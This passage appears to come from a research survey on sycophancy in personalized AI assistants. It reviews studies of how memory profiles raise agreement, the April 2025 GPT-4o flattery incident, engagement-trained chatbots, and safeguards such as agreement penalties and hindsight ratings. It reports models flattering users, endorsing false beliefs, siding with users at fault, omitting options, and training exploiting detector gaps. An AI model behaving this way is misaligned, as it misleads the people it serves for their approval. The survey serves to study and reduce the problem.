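The profile also came with a prompt to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Long chats on unrelated topics, which revealed nothing about the student, also raised sycophancy, by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. Much of the full histories' effect on these two models may therefore have been unrelated to who the student was.

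A model has to detect a student's political views before it can echo them, whereas it can excuse someone it knows nothing about. Two of the models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference overall, but explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

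### Profiles that match the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether any extra text makes models more agreeable or only text about the user. They generated 3,298 messages, each containing a claim, for 953 invented users and gave the messages to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed author directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, according to the grader described earlier. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about math, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points.

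Some of this spread may come from the models' different starting rates, which ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% without personalization. As in the earlier worked example, a model that almost never agrees with a false claim may need a much stronger push before its rate visibly rises.

The profile had less effect when it was farther from the message. With 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of math and science between them, the total increase was only 2.42 points. Long conversations in the voice of an invented user also raised the rate, by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that user had not written the message.

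Whether a message's author seemed open to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without personalization, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose authors seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose authors seemed open to it.

### Leaning toward a stated preference

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with PRISK, a test they introduce in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Thirteen models answered questions with no context, with a profile, with retrieved past conversations, or with both. The profile had ten entries, including age, health, emotional state and preferences.

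To measure sycophancy, a judge model compared each answer with a general one and scored from 0 to 100 how well it avoided drifting toward the user's preferences. The 13 models averaged 87 without context, 67 with past conversations, 31 with the profile and 25 with both. The "61.7%" decline that Wang and colleagues report is the drop in points from the first average to the last, not an increase in the number of users the models gave in to.

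A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong. If someone who hates debt asks whether to buy or rent a home, an answer that leans toward renting lowers the score, even if renting would suit that person better. The test does show how closely the answers follow the profile. When the researchers reversed the profile's stated preference, 94.8% of the answers moved to the opposite side.

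One of their results comes closer to measuring error. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with people who were clearly at fault, and adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5 percentage points.

Personalization also narrowed the advice. For open-ended questions, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to a particular user, then measured what share of them the model mentioned. The average fell from 81% without context to 40% with both kinds of context. The list already took the user's circumstances into account, so the model was leaving out relevant options. Omitting them is closer to creating an echo chamber than agreeing with a single claim is, because the user never learns what the assistant left out.

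Wang and colleagues then told some of the models to consider whether the personal information was needed before answering. This stopped most of the irrelevant references to the user but did much less for sycophancy, so a model can evidently stop mentioning the profile and still favor answers that fit it. On sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 14.9 to 34.0, still far below its 99.8 without context.

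### Advisers and debating partners

Information about the user does not always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with randomly generated personas that listed traits such as age, education, intelligence and personality. The personas included no opinion on the question being asked, and the models had no instructions about how to use the personas. A judge model compared each personalized answer with one written without a persona, so 50% in the table means no difference.

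| Task | What the judge looked for | How often the personalized answer showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Quarrels in which the user was at fault | Accepting the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Quarrels in which the user was at fault | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Debate, after the user strongly disagreed | Openness to the user's position | 72.6% |

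Personalized answers were warmer in both kinds of advice, but they challenged the framing of advice questions more often and conceded more in debates. In longer, ten-round debates, tested on only one model, a persona alone did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position, but rebuttals that drew on the persona's invented life experience did.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role. They argue that an adviser uses what it knows about someone to diagnose the problem, while a social peer uses it to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but they did not change the role alone while keeping the question the same. The advice and debate tasks differ in their questions and in what the judge measured. The quarrels also called for an adviser, but showed no gain in independence.

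A model can also challenge a user's framing without correcting a mistake. If told that a user is disorganized, it might reframe almost any problem as a lack of discipline, and the judge would count that as independence.

### Why the tests disagree

The choice of models can't explain most of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in three of the four tests. A profile raised its sycophancy by 45 points in Jain et al.'s test and by at most 21.4 points in Bhattacharjee et al.'s. In PRISK, its resistance score fell from 55.1 to 0.9.

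The contents of the profile probably explain more. Kelley and Riedl's personas gave little indication of which answer the user wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' profiles described the person the claim was written for, and PRISK's profiles included explicit preferences. The effects grow in roughly that order. Jain and colleagues' result doesn't fit this pattern, because their profiles had little to do with the quarrels. But someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has already hinted at the answer they hope for, and the prompt to personalize may have encouraged the models to give it.

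The tests also measure different things. An answer that gently sides with the user without endorsing any false claim could pass Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, fail Jain and colleagues' and score very low on PRISK. Questions about people's own conduct also leave more room for judgment than questions of fact. Kelley and Riedl found that personas did not systematically make models more likely to give in on a test of factual knowledge.

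None of the four tested a commercial memory system. Jain and colleagues could not reach one through companies' developer interfaces. The size of the effect in a real product will depend on what the memory contains and how the product's developers tell the model to use it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant becoming more sycophantic involved ratings as well as memory. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day.

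According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

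An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings score the agreeing answer two points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 points, so training now favors it even though neither signal has changed.

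For part of the reward, then, OpenAI no longer relied on separate raters. Users of the deployed model rated replies to their own prompts. But OpenAI describes a reward for a single shared model, so the case doesn't show what fitting a reward to each person would do.

It also doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The update included fresher data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each may have played a part. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The controlled tests, all published later, give more reason to suspect a broad effect, though not in every model.

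OpenAI's testing missed the problem partly because it again relied on users' reactions. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company found that they liked it, based on their thumbs-ups, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of accuracy, it was bound to do well on a test of whether it pleased users.

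OpenAI's standard evaluations covered skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the early users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The added weight on long-term satisfaction should help against flattery that people soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that a reward that arrives weeks later can also favor an assistant that has changed what satisfies the user.

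### Training for longer chats

Companies had already trained chatbots on users' behavior. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes experiments on Chai, a platform for chatting with AI characters. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue after a message, another whether the user would accept the message without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. Each served a separate group of new users, whom the researchers followed for up to 30 days.

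A reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations much more than one that predicted whether the user would ask for another message. Using a reward model also reduced the rate at which users stopped coming back.

These rewards came from what users did, which avoids one weakness of ratings on Chai, where very few messages received a single star. But people may stay because a chatbot is good company or because it tells them what they want to hear, and retention figures don't show which. Users in each group also shared reward models, which predicted what a user would do next. The models did not reward a chatbot for bringing a particular person back on day 30, though the researchers measured retention as an outcome.

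### Conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared users' ratings with the risks in their conversations. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that kept them from reading the conversations directly. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace the person's value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because they usually can't tell from a transcript what happened to the person afterward.

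The most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. When beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation, and Claude seldom made things up. Typically the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. Most of these conversations escalated. This pattern resembles the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a bot selectively strengthened whatever opinion the user had just voiced.

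Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups more often than average, for each of the three kinds of risk. If Anthropic used these ratings as a model's only reward, training would probably favor such conversations.

The comparison is observational, however, so it doesn't establish that changing people's beliefs raised the ratings. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and someone who badly wants advice may be grateful for it whether or not it distorts their judgment.

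User ratings can also come too early to capture harm. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said that they regretted it and that the words weren't theirs. A thumbs-up given when the draft appears can't reflect that regret. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them went on believing them, so even a later rating might not have revealed the harm.

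Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so replacing users' thumbs-ups with such a model would not reliably solve the problem.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown. Claude, the people who leave ratings, or their level of trust in AI may have changed.

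### Who writes the notes

A memory profile influences later answers, so it matters who decides what goes into it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. They searched the message before each entry for requests such as "remember" or "note that" and found such a request for only 84 entries. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a detectable request.

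Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, over 95% of entries, among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search allowed for misspellings and covered four languages. Either search could have missed unusually worded requests, but probably too few to change the result. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

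About half the entries that Dash and colleagues examined recorded something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% described desires, including preferences and goals, and 11% described beliefs. So nearly two in five entries recorded what a user wanted. In this respect, real memories resemble PRISK's profiles more than the lists of traits that Kelley and Riedl used.

A judge model rated 77% of entries as stated directly by the user or fairly paraphrased, and 9% as poorly supported or unsupported. In one small error, ChatGPT noted that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for bands like Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT could also turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Similarly, an assistant could turn a single question about taking leftover antibiotics for a cold into a note that the user treats colds with antibiotics, and might later treat that as a preference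 to respect.

Dash and colleagues suggest that old notes may also influence new ones. On average, 47% of the words in a note appeared in the message that triggered it. The figure rose to 84% when they added the rest of the conversation and all the earlier notes, though a longer text would contain more matching words in any case. If old notes do influence new ones, an early misreading could persist through memory alone, as in PAHF, without any reward. Neither study measured whether these notes made ChatGPT agree with people more.

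### What companies disclose

Companies have published more about what data their assistants use than about what they do with each person's ratings. According to Jain and colleagues, Google's Gemini can use a person's search history as context, and Meta's AI app draws on activity from Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI lets people read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that people can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer, and edit or delete it.

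None of these descriptions mentions a reward model fitted to one user, or weights retrained on one user's ratings. This is only weak evidence that no major company uses either, because companies don't publish their full training methods. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said users would be able to influence their interactions directly through real-time feedback. It did not say whether that feedback would change the model's instructions, its memory or a reward.

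OpenAI has been more specific about how it judges memory. Its tests check whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information up to date. OpenAI does not describe a test of whether memory makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with a mistake, although the sycophancy tests it promised in 2025 might cover this.

A company might not need per-user rewards to get similar results. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a single shared model learned to treat vulnerable users differently because it trained on users' ratings while reading notes about those users. OpenAI has used ratings as a reward for a shared model, and ChatGPT reads notes about its users. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it keeps those notes attached to the conversations when it trains on the ratings. If it does, the model could learn which kinds of people reward agreement,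 even though its weights are the same for everyone.

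## Safeguards that bring back a second judge

A separate rater might not share the user's mistakes, and the deployed assistant could not win that rater over. Personalized training can lose both protections. Developers can keep personalization and still partly restore them by letting something other than the user's reaction decide part of the reward or part of the answer. Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards on shared models, so the evidence that they would work with a per-user reward model is indirect.

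### Limits on what a user can personalize

One approach leaves matters of taste to the user and keeps a common standard for accuracy. The person with the cold could choose short, blunt or cheerful answers, but every version would explain that antibiotics do nothing against cold viruses.

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues sort the rules into three tiers. In the first, the company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal. In the second, that company or the maker of an application adds its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics. In the third, users set their preferences, which cannot override rules from the first two tiers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users could freely choose tone and style. They largely leave companies to decide what belongs in the second tier, so a rule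 requiring the assistant to correct factual errors would have to come from the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules with a similar structure. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may pick up preferences about tone and style from context, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. So months of thumbs-ups for reassuring answers should not make the model less accurate. A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, which at least makes the change visible.

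*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets businesses adjust Claude's behavior within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it further within the limits each business sets. It also calls for Claude to avoid sycophancy, and treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable only if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection.

These rules describe how a finished model should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them and that training sometimes teaches behavior that conflicts with them. The GPT-4o update was probably an example. More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that after targeted training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance and also improved in other areas. That training, however, did not have to counteract a per-user reward.

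Developers who use a per-user reward model also need a way to enforce the limit, because fitting a reward to a user's choices does not by itself separate tone from accuracy.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to enforce a common standard inside the reward. For prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

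corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, as before. The aim is to keep training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start.

The right size for λ follows from the formula for ideal training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and then rescales. Let m1 be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m0 the same average over its correcting answers. Without a penalty, training changes the odds of agreement to

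new odds = old odds × m1 / m0

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m1 by e^(−βλ). The odds therefore stay where they started if

e^(−βλ) × m1 = m0

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) × log(m1 / m0)

If m1 is smaller than m0, the formula gives a negative number. In that case, Shapira and colleagues set λ to zero, because training already makes the model agree less.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored one point more than every correcting answer. If corrections score c, then m1 is e^(β(c + 1)) and m0 is e^(βc). Their ratio is e^β, so λ = (1/β) × β = 1, however hard developers train the model. With β at 2, ordinary training raised agreement from 20% to 65%. A penalty of 1 cancels the one-point advantage and returns agreement to 20%.

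An average gap of 1 can require a penalty larger than 1, because training strongly favors the highest-scoring answers. Suppose half of the agreeing answers score the same as corrections and the other half score two points more. With β at 2, the ratio m1 / m0 is about 27.8 and the required penalty is 1.66. A penalty of 1 would leave the agreement rate at 48%.

The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers equally, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. This is useful for personalization because a user's taste for warmth or brevity still decides which correction they get. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more than the starting model, the one trained with the penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They have not tested the penalty in practice, and it doesn't reduce agreement that was there before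 training, so a model that already endorsed half of its users' false beliefs would go on doing so.

Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. With per-user rewards, the rate could still differ widely between users. In the earlier example, where half the users want agreement and half want correction, a shared penalty of about 0.53 keeps the average at 20%, but the model agrees with the first group 39% of the time and with the second about 1%. To protect the first group, developers would have to calculate a penalty from each user's own reward model.

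### Detecting what to penalize

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of this general kind. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to tell sycophantic answers from others, and subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. For each of 300 poems, a language model wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback and the system kept the one with the highest reward. They measured how much more positive the feedback was when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more drafts widened this difference with the original reward but narrowed it with the penalty.

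The experiment supports the basic idea, but praise for a poem is easier to recognize than agreement with a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. They also chose among drafts instead of training the language model against the probe. Their method needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which a company would have if it built its own per-user reward models.

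For false beliefs, a detector has to recognize both that the user is mistaken and that the answer endorses the mistake. If it flags a true belief as false, the penalty trains the model to dispute the truth. Endorsement is difficult to detect when the answer only implies agreement, for example by giving a dosing schedule for antibiotics without saying whether they would help.

Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors. In the worked example with a gap of 1 and β at 2, suppose the detector catches explicit endorsements but misses bare schedules, and that each makes up half of the agreeing answers before training. A penalty of 1 then leaves the true agreement rate at 51%, compared with 65% without a penalty. The detected rate would fall from 10% before training to 6% after it, because training has shifted agreement into the form the detector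 misses. Developers would need a different test, preferably with human checks, to notice the remaining agreement.

### Rewards that cannot favor sycophancy

A reward made of labeled parts lets developers see which behaviors it encourages. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 scoring items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. LoRe and PReF also use weighted sums, but their features have no labels.

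Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights of 89 items to rankings by three open models guided by the constitution. In the reward fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings, sycophancy had a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Giving a judge model a written rule therefore did not ensure that the model applied it, but the labeled weight made the failure easy to find.

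The researchers can score sycophancy without deciding whether the user is mistaken. They remove the user's opinion from the prompt, have the model answer again several times, and use a grader to compare the new answers with the original. If the substance changes, the opinion probably caused the change. The new answers serve as the missing check because they show what the model would have told someone who expressed no view.

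In the test, models rated the same poems and math solutions after the user claimed to like or dislike them. Raising the penalty on sycophancy brought the two ratings closer together in all three models. It did the same for written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score.

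Developers can also rule out positive weights for undesirable behaviors from the start. In a second version of the reward, Gaebler and colleagues required every undesirable behavior to have a weight of zero or less and every desirable one a weight of zero or more. The rankings still determined the size of each weight. Gaebler and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar.

The earlier user whose five chosen answers were both warmer and more agreeing shows how this rule would affect a per-user reward model. Without the rule, warmth and agreement each had a weight of 0.82. If the weight on agreement can't be positive, it falls to zero and the weight on warmth rises to about 1.18. The model then predicts that the user is equally likely to pick an agreeing answer or a correction if both are equally warm. But some of the preference for agreement has moved into the weight on warmth,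 which the rule permits, so when the agreeing answer is also a point warmer, the model still predicts that the user will prefer it 76% of the time, down from 84% without the rule.

Gaebler and colleagues point out that a behavior's absence from the scoring items could serve the same purpose. A stricter design would leave out any item that depends on the user's opinion, so that the reward could not directly favor agreement. Their gender bias experiments give this some support. The items could measure whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which group it favored. When they added stereotyped choices to the ranking data, GPT-OSS models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped job recommendations, while those trained with the itemized reward barely changed.

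Leaving out the user's opinion would disadvantage people who want to be challenged, because the reward couldn't learn that preference either. The sign rule is better for them, since it still allows a negative weight on agreement. Neither approach has a published test on individual users' ratings. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from ready-made answers, which gave the model fewer chances to exploit gaps in the scoring than full reinforcement learning would.

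### A fixed reader and a later verdict

Other safeguards keep the user's verdict but change how it is interpreted or when the user gives it. Kongsilp's frozen reader prevents training from changing how the system interprets a user's reactions, but it still relies on the user's opinion, and it passed on customers' thanks for tasks that had failed. It can also misjudge unfamiliar situations. When Kongsilp trained the second version with one type of task left out at a time, the reader misclassified up to 8.1% of the negative reactions to that type as approval, well above its target of 3%. Filters that reject harmful conversations add a check on content, but the assistants that Williams and colleagues trained learned from the conversations that got through.

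Delaying the rating lets the evaluator once again check an assistant's advice against its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate ratings reward an assistant for raising people's expectations. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a second model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator then rates the assistant in light of that outcome. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, so overselling a television can change what the user buys but not whether the purchase meets their needs.

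Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated users, then tested them with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products' hidden features. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the assistant. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Participants rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

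| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Unlike the immediate ratings, the later ratings distinguished a good assistant from a misleading one. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the assistant trained with hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 for the one trained on immediate ratings. This improvement is small, so training with hindsight probably helps most with the kind of decision used in training.

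Hindsight works well for televisions because the buyer soon finds out whether the picture is 8K. The person with the cold will recover after taking antibiotics and may then be even more pleased with the schedule. A simulation could show them that they would have recovered without antibiotics, but the judgment would then depend on the simulator's medical knowledge.

Liang and colleagues' theory also keeps the user's preferences fixed, so it covers people who expected the wrong outcome but not people whose standards have changed. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would still approve of his conversion a year later. Waiting for real consequences instead of simulating them also gives the assistant more time to influence the person before the rating.

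### Answers without the profile

An assistant can also get a second opinion from itself by answering without knowing who is asking. Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style should vary between users. A developer could enforce this by withholding the user's profile while the model works out the answer, then applying their preferences for tone and length.

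Withholding profiles would remove the text that raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. It should also work better than telling a model to consider whether the profile is relevant, which did little to reduce sycophancy on PRISK. But Tolety and colleagues present an argument without experiments, so the case for withholding profiles rests on evidence of the harm profiles do.

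The system would first have to recognize which requests need a neutral answer. A question about how to take leftover antibiotics looks like a request for instructions, and the false belief behind it is only implied. The assistant also needs some facts about the user to answer accurately. Withholding a penicillin allergy to keep it impartial would make it more dangerous. Developers could withhold opinions and wishes while keeping medical facts, but notes often mix them. A note that a user "treats colds with antibiotics" records a habit, but the model can also infer from it what the user would like to hear.

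Without the profile, the model still receives the user's message, which may hint at the answer they want. If training has adjusted the model's weights to one user, removing the profile doesn't undo that, so the developer would also have to switch off the personal weights.

Tolety and colleagues consider the risk of sycophancy lowest for objective questions and highest for subjective ones, where there is no clear truth to compare an answer with. Withholding the user's profile works best where the risk is lowest, because useful advice on a subjective question, such as whether to leave a job, depends on the user's goals and circumstances.

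### The objection from autonomy

Any second judge applies its own standards, which the user may have good reason to reject. People are entitled to their own religious outlook, politics and idea of a good life. Kirk and colleagues see personalization as beneficial partly because companies and crowdworkers no longer decide which values come first. They also describe any decision about the limits of personalization as subjective and contentious. The objection to a second judge is strongest for members of minorities, because a shared reward model already averages out their preferences, and a second judge could discount them again in the name of accuracy.

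The safeguards give this worry some support. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, Gaebler and colleagues moved their models' political leanings across a range comparable to that of existing models. A company that can set the weight on sycophancy can set the weight on politics too. Labeled weights would make the change easier to discover, but only if the company lets outsiders see them.

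The objection is weaker in the antibiotics case, because a correction gives the person a fact they need and still leaves them to decide what to take. Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to voice concerns about a user's choice but respect decisions within the user's own life. In a quarrel with a friend, it is harder to separate correcting the user from deciding for them. Sycophancy tests that use Reddit posts treat forum readers' verdicts as the standard, and a user may reasonably ask why strangers should decide how loyal a friend ought to be. Tolety and colleagues question whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when no answer is clearly true.

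Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, offers a partial reply in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She argues that people across cultures share some ethics, such as disliking manipulation and wanting others to look out for them without being paternalistic. This supports a ban on deceiving users to win their approval, but it doesn't settle what counts as paternalism. Two people who dislike paternalism can still disagree about whether an assistant should question a decision to stop taking medication.

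A common standard is therefore easier to defend when it covers factual claims and deception than when it covers how someone should live. Many requests involve both. A company could reduce the conflict by having the assistant state the relevant facts once and then help with any lawful choice the user makes, though some users would still find it intrusive to be told the facts.

### Authorizing the check in advance

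One reply to the objection is that the user can choose the second judge. At the start, a user might tell the assistant to correct their factual errors even if they later complain. The standard would still be the user's own, but later displeasure would not affect the reward, so the assistant would gain nothing by wearing down the user's wish for correction. Some users already write such instructions. Tolety and colleagues propose controls that let people choose how closely an assistant aligns with them or ask for contrasting views.

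This works best when the person can recognize a correction, as a programmer usually can. The person with the cold might sign the same agreement and then decide that it doesn't cover the antibiotics, because they think the assistant is wrong. The agreement is a check only if someone other than the user decides whether the user made an error, which means a stranger is judging again.

The agreement also needs a rule for people who change their minds. OpenAI's published rules let an explicit instruction override the default of truthfulness, so a user could give that instruction after the assistant has gradually persuaded them. But if the user can't cancel the agreement, their earlier self controls what they hear, which is a form of reward lock-in. A waiting period would stop decisions made in anger, but not a lasting change that the assistant had caused. Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob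 and Diana show why no rule based only on the person's scores can distinguish such a change from healthy growth.

Developers could let users cancel at any time but exclude the cancellation, and every rating that follows it, from training. Users would keep control of the assistant, and the assistant would gain no reward from persuading them to cancel. But it would also stop learning from anyone who cancelled, which defeats much of the purpose of a reward model that adapts to its user.

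Advance permission also does little for the people most at risk. Someone who mainly wants reassurance is unlikely to ask for correction, and someone an assistant has already misled may ask it to protect the mistaken belief. A company could make correction the default and let users opt out, which would probably protect more people. But then the company has chosen the standard for users, and a user's failure to opt out is weak evidence that they authorized it.
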